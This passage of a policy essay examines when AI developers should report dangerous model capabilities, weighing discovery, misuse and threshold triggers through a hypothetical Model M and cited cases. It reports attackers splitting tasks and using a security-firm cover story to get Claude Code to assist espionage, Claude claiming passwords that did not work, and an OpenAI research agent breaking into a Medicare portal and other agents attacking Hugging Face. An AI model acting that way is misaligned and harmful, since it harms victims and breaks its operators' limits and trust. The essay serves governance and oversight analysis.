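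The coordinator then sends serious reports to a working group of defenders, led by an agency with the right expertise, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. The group checks the finding and decides on a response. It might ask the developer to restrict the model, test other models with the same technique, or get DNA suppliers to screen orders more carefully. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the president and the National Security Council take over coordinating the response.

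In one of the paper's two examples, a developer finds partway through training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. Agencies verify this and use the model to find and patch flaws. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. In the other example, academics testing a biological design tool before release find that it can help design viruses.

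M is a harder test than either example because the public is already using it. O'Brien and colleagues say that defenders can prevent misuse only if malicious people either do not know about the capability or cannot get access to a model that has it. Because M is on public sale, defenders cannot rely on lack of access until the restriction on 15 September. They cannot rely on ignorance either, because someone had already misused M for the task in May. Early notice would still have helped defenders, mainly because it could have led to an earlier restriction.

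Keeping the report private for long would make less sense for M than for an unreleased model. Likely targets need to know what to defend against, and a public warning helps attackers much less once the developer has restricted access. If people have already downloaded the weights, however, restricting access does not stop them from using the model, so defenders need time to prepare before any announcement.

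### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The government scheme lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to create a stronger reporting system, but suggested that the reporting required by the order could continue if Congress did not act.

The closest working arrangement to appear since then is probably a private one. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced that all its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information with each other. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

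- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm to society.

Incidents are not a category, so a member could share the finding about M as a capability of concern without showing that anyone had misused it.

It is less clear how often members have done this. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers. It gives security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols as examples, but no newly discovered capabilities. The Forum may have good reasons for not naming any, but outsiders cannot tell whether members regularly share them.

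The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, describes incident reporting as a reaction to a specific event that meets set criteria. It treats a novel capability as something a developer may choose to tell a government about. The Forum wants to keep this voluntary sharing separate from legal duties to report, and warns against information-sharing schemes that trigger those duties, because companies would then share less.

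Under this division, M's developer could tell five competitors on 20 August and leave the regulator to find out later. The competitors could use the information to test their own models, which is valuable, but they cannot restrict M, and their warnings to the people it might be used against would lack a regulator's authority. The Forum's members also have an interest in keeping capability reports voluntary, since they would have to file many of them if reporting were compulsory.

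A rule like section 8(e) would partly address the Forum's worry about discouraging sharing. A developer with convincing evidence would have to report it whether or not it told its competitors, so sharing would add no further duty for that developer.

If a competitor learns through the sharing scheme which technique brought out M's ability, and its own model is similar, a prudent person might expect that model to have the ability too. That expectation could start the competitor's own deadline, which the competitor could avoid by leaving the scheme. To prevent that, a regulator could give recipients a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to test their models before the deadline starts.

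### The deadline and the danger

The reporting deadline should run from discovery, but discovery describes the danger poorly because the danger can exist before anyone finds it. Suppose that in M's case the researcher had succeeded on 20 March instead of 20 August. The developer could have reported five months earlier, so the deadline should be five months earlier too, but the hazardous condition would still have begun on 1 March.

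Suppose that another model, N, came out on 1 August with the same ability, and the same researcher discovered that ability on 20 August. Reports that gave only the discovery date would look the same for M and N, but the public had access to M for 172 days before the discovery and to N for 19. A regulator who asked both developers to search 19 days of logs would miss M's misuse in May.

The reporting form suggested by O'Brien and colleagues omits when the public first had access to the capability, though it covers the model's identity, the tests run during training and before release, the developer's safeguards and the computing power used in training. It also leaves out fine-tuning techniques, to protect trade secrets. If fine-tuning brought out the capability, a regulator may need to know the technique to work out when others could have used it.

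Counting discoveries would also give a misleading picture of which developers are dangerous. Suppose one developer retests ten old models and finds problems in three, while another retests none. The records would list three discoveries for the first developer and none for the second, even though the second may have more dangerous models on the market.

The discovery date is sometimes also the date the danger begins. In the earlier case of the strange string of characters, suppose nobody else could realistically have found the string and the researcher posts it online on the day of the discovery. The public can use the ability from that day, so the discovery and onset dates are the same. But the danger comes from the posting. If the researcher had told only the developer, the discovery date would have been the same, but the public would still have had no practical way to use the ability.

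Discovery is a weaker trigger for reporting when a capability emerges gradually. Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that small gains can add up to a serious risk without any single jump that prompts a response. Suppose M succeeds at the task 2% of the time with the tools available in March, 4% with May's tools and 7% with July's. The developer may learn of each increase but consider none of them new enough to report. Developers would therefore need to report regularly on what their released models can do with current tools, in addition to reporting discoveries.

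## First misuse as the reportable event

A regulator could also require a report only when someone misuses a model's dangerous ability. For Model M, the reportable event would be the misuse on 10 May, not the researcher's success on 20 August. Existing rules on AI incidents are closer to this than to a rule based on discovery.

### The case for waiting

A misuse happens at a particular time and usually has a victim. An investigator can read the logs, ask the victim what happened and compare the two. A researcher's finding is easier to dispute, because people can question whether the tools were realistic, whether the prompt contained the answer, or whether anyone would bother to do the task outside a test. An attack on a real target settles most of these questions.

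Waiting for the first misuse also screens out speculative reports. An ability that nobody misuses never produces a report, so this rule relies less than a discovery rule on limits to which abilities count. It also avoids alerting attackers to abilities they haven't noticed.

When a regulator counts discoveries, developers that retest their old models look worse than careless developers. Counting misuses instead would be fairer to them, but it would be unfair to developers that search their logs thoroughly and so find misuses that others miss.

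A misuse rule still has to define misuse. Someone may ask M for help, get a usable answer the next day and do harm months later, as could happen with a biological weapon. If the rule requires harm, the regulator gets the strongest evidence but hears about the case only after the harm has happened.

### What two AI laws count as an incident

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. The European Commission's draft reporting guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the definition in Article 3(49). An "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Neither someone's conduct nor a state of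 the model is enough without one of these results. The Commission wants to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible, but Article 3(49) has no counterpart to the OECD's hazards, which need only be able to lead to harm.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If M is such a model and the May misuse seriously injured someone, its developer would have to report the misuse. M did what its user asked, so it did not malfunction, and the misuse would be reportable only as an "incident" that "indirectly" led to the injury. The definition of a serious incident would not cover the 198 days during which the public could use M for the task.

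California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incident". According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models large developers*, both developers and members of the public can report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds require harm:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them;
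- death or injury from a loss of control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The remaining kind requires conduct by the model. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The deception counts because of what it reveals about the model, even if nobody is hurt, and a capability discovery matters for the same reason. But a researcher who shows that M can do a dangerous task has not shown that M deceived anyone, so the finding would not qualify.

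Lawmakers amended the law to limit certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the May misuse did enough harm to qualify, M's developer would have until 27 October to report it.

### Vulnerabilities that attackers already use

The closest precedent for a misuse rule comes from cybersecurity. Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting duties for makers of hardware and software that can connect to a network. These duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the Act's main product requirements (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Until then, companies had relied mostly on voluntary sharing to disclose vulnerabilities, according to *Get Ready*, a law firm's guide to the new duties (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues,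 2026).

Manufacturers must report a vulnerability when reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor is exploiting it. They must also report severe security incidents. For an exploited vulnerability, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, then a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. A manufacturer that knows of a serious flaw but has no evidence that anyone has exploited it does not have to report it under the exploited-vulnerability requirement.

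Article 14 therefore uses an event to trigger a report about a condition. The attack starts the reporting period, but the report has to describe the flaw, which may have been in the product for years. An AI rule could similarly require the developer, after the first known misuse, to report the model's ability as well as what the attacker did.

One reason to limit the duty to exploited flaws is that large software makers know of many flaws at any time, and attackers never use most of them. An exploited flaw endangers people now, so it makes sense for the authorities to hear about it first.

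Secrecy is another reason. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that the reports will create a register of dangerous flaws, often before a patch exists, and that this register is "an extraordinary target". The EU has responded with rules that let authorities delay disclosure. A register of every known flaw would be much more valuable to a thief, because at least one attacker already knows about each exploited flaw, but possibly none know about the others.

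The main argument against this choice is that the duty begins only after somebody has been attacked. The manufacturer must also know about the attack, a boundary that Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* describes as "knowledge rather than existence". Manufacturers do not have to search their older products for problems, but a customer's complaint or a news story can start the reporting period.

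This reliance on outsiders works better for ordinary software than it would for M. When attackers exploit a flaw in a product, its users may notice the break-in, and security firms can often trace it to the flaw and tell the manufacturer. If an attacker uses M to write malicious code, the victim can see the code but probably can't tell which model wrote it. The evidence linking the code to M may exist only in the developer's logs, which nobody has read.

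### How long a misuse rule would wait

The delay depends heavily on how often someone notices a misuse. Suppose each misuse has the same independent chance d of being noticed, and that people notice it either straight away or never. The expected number of misuses up to and including the first one noticed is

N = 1 / d

If people notice one misuse in five, N is 5, so on average there are four unnoticed misuses before the one that leads to a report. If misuses happen every three months on average, the first report arrives after about 15 months. Better monitoring reduces N, but even perfect monitoring cannot bring it below 1. Waiting for a misuse may be acceptable for a fraud that costs each victim a few hundred dollars, but it would be a poor rule for an ability that could kill thousands of people the first time someone uses it.

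M's developer does not notice the misuse until 12 October, day 225. On Article 14's timetable, the early warning would be due on 13 October and the fuller notification on 15 October. Both dates come after the researcher has found the ability and the developer has restricted access, so the report cannot help the regulator shorten the public's exposure.

The deadline for the final report makes no sense in this case. If the restriction on 15 September counts as the fix, the final report would be due on 29 September, 13 days before the developer knew of any misuse. Article 14 is written for a manufacturer that learns of an attack and then repairs the flaw, whereas M's developer restricts the capability and only later learns that someone has already misused it.

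A misuse report in October would still have some value. The developer could warn the victim, the police could look for the attacker, and other developers could check their own logs for the same method. But the developer might never have found the misuse. If it kept conversations for only 90 days, it would have deleted the evidence on 8 August, before the researcher found the ability. The public would have had the same 198 days of access, but a misuse rule would have produced no report.

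### The GTG-1002 campaign

A real case of misuse can show how much a developer learns from an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

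Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detection. The account gives no start date for the campaign, so readers cannot tell how long the attackers had been active before Anthropic detected them.

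The attackers built software that split each operation into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave these to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it.

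Anthropic says in its shorter announcement that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected them to keep improving, but was struck by "how quickly they have done so at scale". The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, and wrote their own code to connect those tools to Claude.

The campaign did show that such a setup could get into the networks of major companies and government agencies with little human supervision, and that a cover story could get Claude to take part. It also showed that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. An evaluation on an artificial network can easily miss such errors, and knowing about them would help a regulator judge how useful the model was to a real attacker.

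Anthropic presents the GTG-1002 attack as an escalation of a trend it was already tracking, and it responded by improving its detection of misuse. It does not report changing any capability rating because of the campaign, so GTG-1002 is not a documented case of a developer rating a model's capabilities too low. A report under a misuse rule would have described an attack that combined mostly known abilities in a new way.

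Anthropic also corrected its report a day after publication. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. If a developer can make this mistake two months after detection, a notice sent within 24 hours will probably contain worse ones, so a misuse rule needs a way to correct reports, just as a discovery rule does.

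### An event found late and a condition recognised late

The ability and the misuse are different kinds of discovery, but they are easy to confuse because the developer of M learns about both after the fact. A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows the difference.

OpenAI was testing an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked an agent running on the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, puts the breach between about 4am and 5am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was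 still 18 June in the United States.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed at the time. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company began reviewing earlier training and test runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for tips about security flaws. Agency staff saw the email the next afternoon. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, the public did not hear of the breach until 24 September.

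The breach was an event that was over before anyone knew about it, and finding it sooner would not have undone it. M's ability, while the public could use it, was a condition. It was still endangering people when the researcher found it, so recognising it even a day earlier would have reduced the exposure.

| | When it happened or lasted | When someone found it | Still going on when found? |
|---|---|---|---|
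| Breach of the Medicare portal (event) | 19 June | By 12 August | No |
| Flaw in the portal (condition) | 19 June or earlier, to about mid-September | By 12 August | Yes |
| Misuse of M (event) | 10 May | 12 October | No |
| Public access to M's dangerous ability (condition) | 1 March to 15 September | 20 August | Yes |

OpenAI's delay mattered even though the breach was over, because the flaw in the portal remained. The agent had found a way to make the server run commands without an account or password. OpenAI knew of this by 12 August, but Services Australia did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September, and another attacker could have exploited it during those 34 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's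 email.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Kwon said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Partial information can be wrong, however. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early notice with that error would still have let the agency close the hole sooner.

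The breach probably falls outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody seems to have been hurt and no account suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to escape its monitoring. A rule that requires reports only after harm can therefore exclude an AI agent's break-in to a government system, as well as a dangerous ability that nobody has used.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and treat an event as another example of a condition they have already disclosed. In another 2026 episode, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, in The Next Web, reports that OpenAI had treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident but considered the wiki posts a case of misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) similar to ones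 it had already shared. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* quotes the company as saying that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". A website owner who knows that agents tend to do something still does not know whether they have done it on that site.

### When the misuse reveals the ability

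A developer can also first learn what its model can do from an incident. Suppose the researcher had never tested M, and the developer had found the May misuse during a routine search of its logs on 12 October. The conversation would show M completing a task that the developer believed it could not do. The developer would then have discovered both an event that ended in May and a condition that was still going on. Even if the developer restricted access the same day, the public would have been exposed for 225 days instead of 198.

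In this version, the deadline starts on the same date whether the rule is based on discovery or on misuse, but a misuse report alone could still mislead the regulator. An account of what happened on 10 May might describe one attacker, one victim and a banned account, and the regulator could conclude that the problem was over. Banning the attacker doesn't stop M's other users from using the same ability, so the developer would also have to report that it remains available.

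Logs can make a model's contribution look larger than it was, for instance if the attacker got the difficult part from another model. The developer should therefore rerun the task on new targets, as it would to check a researcher's claim, before it concludes that M has the ability. It can report the misuse and warn the victim without waiting for the results, since neither depends on how much of the work M did.

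The Medicare breach revealed less about ability than this version of M's history would. Kwon told the hearing that the breaches were "not super sophisticated", and by June OpenAI already knew that its models could find and exploit some software flaws. The more surprising finding was that an agent with an ordinary research question would break into a government server to answer it. Testing only whether the model could hack a server would not have revealed this tendency.

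## Crossing a declared threshold as the reportable event

A regulator could also require a report when a model crosses a capability level that a developer or a law has set in advance. M's developer would then report on 30 September, day 213, when it announces that M has crossed its threshold. That is 41 days after the researcher's success and 15 days after the developer restricted access. Thresholds still have advantages over the other triggers. Much of the delay depends on what people mean by "crossing".

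### What thresholds do well

A declared threshold is less open to the criticism that investigators recognise latent conditions only after an accident, because somebody wrote it down before knowing which models would exceed it. If M's developer stated in February how reliably a model must do the task to count as dangerous, nobody can claim in August that the developer adjusted the standard to fit the finding.

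Thresholds also screen out harmless surprises. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to capabilities that could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must be measurable. The harm must be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Few of the odd abilities that users find in a new model would meet all these criteria.

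Crossing a declared threshold also commits the developer to specific actions, which a discovery alone does not. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and during development for models that reach its Critical threshold, even if it never plans to release them. For Critical cyber capabilities, it committed to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A regulator who learns that a model has reached Critical can therefore check whether the developer is meeting these commitments.

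### Three meanings of "crossing"

When people say that a model has crossed a threshold, they may mean that it has the capability the threshold describes, whether or not anyone knows. They may also mean that the developer has concluded from the evidence that the model has this capability, or that the developer cannot rule it out and is acting as if the model has it.

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how easily people confuse these. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), all past cyberattacks that did severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI had a benchmark for each skill, with a minimum result that it called a canary threshold.

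GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because its simulated networks had no defenders who might notice and interrupt an attack. It treated the model as High anyway, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. But Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'". Someone who read only his post would think OpenAI had concluded that the model was High, when it had left that question open.

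OpenAI took both steps with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the answers might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a program that runs code from web pages. While working on these, Astra found and used two undisclosed flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

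Astra shows how hard it is to date a crossing, even when one company controls the model, the tests and the announcements. OpenAI's post of 7 August says that the company reached its conclusion "last night", which suggests 6 August, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days later, gives the date as 7 August. The company may have reached its conclusion after midnight, but even that ambiguity would matter with a 24-hour deadline. Astra is not an example of a dangerous ability that someone discovered after release, because it was unreleased on both dates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September.

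OpenAI remained in doubt for a further 25 days before reaching a judgement. None of these posts gives the date Astra gained the ability. OpenAI also continued some work on Astra in those weeks, so the model it judged in September may have had slightly different weights from the one it was worried about in August.

| Model and threshold | Has the ability | Developer acts as if it has | Developer judges that it has |
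|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, High | Not established | 5 February 2026 | Not at release |
| GPT-6 Astra, Critical | Date unknown | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
| Model M | By 1 March | 15 September | 30 September |

The 1 March entry for M again assumes that M could do the task from release. That date cannot start a deadline, because nobody knew about the capability then. The date of the developer's judgement is also a poor choice, because a company can take its time over a formal determination, as General Motors did.

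Starting the deadline when the developer can no longer rule the ability out reduces the incentive to keep tests weak. Under a discovery rule, a developer with weak tests finds little and so has little to report. If it had to report whenever its evidence could not exclude a dangerous ability, it could no longer avoid reporting by testing poorly.

Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would cover every model, since no evaluation can set an upper bound on what a model can do. Canary thresholds make the idea workable because the developer chooses in advance which results will count as serious grounds for doubt. When a model reaches them, a regulator can inspect the dated test record. The researcher's success with M on 20 August would presumably reach any sensible canary threshold, so the first notice would be due soon after that date.

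OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, confirms that OpenAI has treated models as crossing thresholds without direct evidence. This is the safer practice, but it can hide a later finding. Suppose M's developer had treated M as above the threshold from March and added the matching safeguards. When the researcher proved the ability in August, M's rating would have stayed the same, so a regulator who collected only changes of rating would not have learned that the suspicion was correct. A developer should therefore report the confirmation even if the safeguards are already in place.

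### Notifications and alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the high-impact capabilities condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

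The two-week deadline works well for computing power, which a developer plans months ahead, but badly for a capability discovered late. If M met the condition on 1 March through a capability that nobody knew about, the deadline passed on 15 March, more than five months before the researcher's test. The alternative starting point doesn't help, because it applies to a model that is going to meet the condition, and M had already met it.

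In practice, Article 52 would probably not apply to the August finding. If M took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer should have notified the Commission before release, and M would stay in the same legal class whatever the researcher found. If M is a smaller model, one dangerous ability would not necessarily make it as capable as the most advanced models.

Article 90 fits M's case better. Under it, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts may send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the condition for systemic risk. The panel has to give its reasons, but it doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed or have an admission from the developer. After an alert, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model.

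If the researcher had told the panel about M on 20 August, the panel could have sent an alert within days, without waiting for the developer to confirm anything. The alert would also have described the risk M posed at the time, which comes close to reporting a condition. But the panel may choose not to send an alert, and it can act only on what people tell it or what it finds out itself.

### Updating a model report

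The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closest to requiring them to report M's ability. Signatories give the AI Office a model report that explains why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined.

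The researcher's result would do this to M's report, which relied on M being unable to do the task. OpenAI lists further training, riskier uses of a model and serious incidents as examples of what could require an update. None of these had happened to M as far as anyone knew in August, but the Code's own list is broader and includes developments suggesting that the original risk assessment was materially inaccurate. What happened on 20 August fits that description.

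The Code has a separate commitment for serious incidents. Signatories send a first report within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the kind of harm. The two duties can arise months apart. M's developer would have to revise its model report after the August finding, but would have to file an incident report only after it found the May misuse in October, and only if the harm met the definition in Article 3(49).

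OpenAI also handles incidents and capability findings separately. Under its response plan, staff investigate possible incidents, then check which authorities they must tell and by when. It updates model reports "as appropriate after completing a systemic risk assessment", with no set number of days. A dangerous capability that the public can still use therefore has a weaker reporting deadline than a misuse that may have ended long ago.

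A second part of the duty could fail in M's case if the developer reads one phrase literally. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed", if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. M's first six-monthly check would fall on about 1 September, twelve days after the researcher's success. By then people would know more about M's capabilities, but the capabilities themselves would not have changed. The first exemption would therefore excuse the developer from the check just when its report had turned out to be wrong. The general duty would still apply, but the wording would be safer if it covered changes in what the developer knows as well as changes in the model.

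### What developers' frameworks cover

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 applies to any "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI gives four examples: new frontier models, much more capable agents, significant changes in how people can use an existing model (such as letting customers fine-tune it), and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. M fits none of these examples, because only the evidence about it has changed.

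Other passages come closer. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to watch for better techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. It also has a fast track for risks that develop quickly, such as those caused by "a change in our understanding of model safety". Staff who learned about M could use this track to get an urgent internal review. But OpenAI sets no deadline for that review and does not commit to telling a regulator the result. By contrast, OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to publish material changes to that framework within 30 days.

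A newer post, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), has a similar gap. It describes three stages (research, internal use and public release), with a safety review before a model advances to the next. A model that is already public has no next stage, so nothing in this sequence would prompt a review of M in August. OpenAI also monitors models after release, which may reveal misuse but would not reveal an ability that nobody had yet tried to use.

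Recording a new capability rating for a released model would be easy. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes to Astra's system card, and on 22 September, 19 days after the release, it added a note about results on updated alignment tests. A revised rating could go in the same list.

Earlier editions of two other developers' frameworks each addressed part of the problem. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards and Anthropic could not provide even interim ones, the company would withdraw it and offer a less capable model in the meantime. This provision covers what to do about M but not whom to notify.

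In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A developer with this policy might have had no reason to tell anyone after restricting M on 15 September, since it could argue that the risk was no longer unmitigated. The regulator would then not hear about the 198 days of exposure.

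### Dangers that no threshold covers

A model cannot cross a threshold that nobody has declared. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers that somebody has already named. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research list without thresholds. If the researcher had found that M was dangerously good at manipulating voters, there might have been no declaration on 30 September.

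Differences in the scale of harm covered leave another gap. OpenAI's framework concerns harm to thousands of people, while its legal compliance document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. An ability that could help someone kill 200 people is serious enough for the compliance document but probably not for the framework. Whether OpenAI reports it could then depend on which document its staff apply.

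A backstop could cover serious dangers outside the declared categories, as Article 90 does with its wording about concrete, identifiable risks. Without limits, it would produce low-value reports, as the US nuclear regulator's design-basis criterion did. To avoid this, the backstop could specify an amount of harm instead of a type of ability. The developer would report any demonstrated ability that could plausibly help someone kill more than 50 people, including abilities nobody had thought of when the model came out. This requires more judgement than a cyber threshold does, so it would work better as a second reporting route than as the main one.

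### Developers that write their own thresholds

A developer usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI has also changed its rules as its models improved. The April 2025 revision allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and that safety experts were divided. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised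 the clearer structure but expressed moderate concern about the thresholds, particularly the one for cybersecurity.

In the same revision, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI may have had good reasons to revise it, since most of the document dated from 2023 and its staff had learned a great deal since then. But a company that revises a threshold while testing a model near it has a conflict of interest, even if its reasons are good.

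Forbidding revisions would leave developers with outdated thresholds. It would be better to let developers revise a threshold but still require them to report against the original. M's developer could file its threshold with the regulator before release, then report if M exceeded either the filed version or the current one. Raising the threshold on 1 August would then not cancel the report due after 20 August. Under an equivalent of the nuclear exception for requirements revised before discovery, it could.

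Developers could also agree on thresholds together. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits, with companies showing that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed one. They would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

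perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better prediction.

Perplexity does not change over time if the weights and the text are fixed. A developer would find it harder to argue about than a holistic judgement, but a threshold based on it alone would miss a case like M's, because better tools or more computing power do not change how well the weights predict the text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity fails to capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its own figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The training-compute presumption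 in the AI Act would also miss a case like M's, since the number of operations used to train M was fixed before its release.

### When the threshold moves and the model does not

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time, everyone has known this since March, and the declared threshold is 50%. On 1 July the developer lowers the threshold to 20%. The model has now crossed the threshold, although it hasn't changed and nobody has learned anything new about what it can do.

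M has not changed, but the developer should still report the reclassification and explain why it lowered the threshold. It should not call the reclassification a discovery. If the developer learned that attackers can easily discard failed attempts, so that a 30% success rate was always enough to do serious damage, M had been dangerous since 1 March and the developer should search its logs from that date. If it simply decided to be more cautious, the regulator needs to know that new duties apply from 1 July, but has no new reason to suspect past harm.

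Some thresholds move without anyone revising them. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as better models appear. M could fall below it within a year while remaining just as dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons avoids this by measuring the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so M could not lose its rating merely because its competitors had caught up.

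### Graded zones

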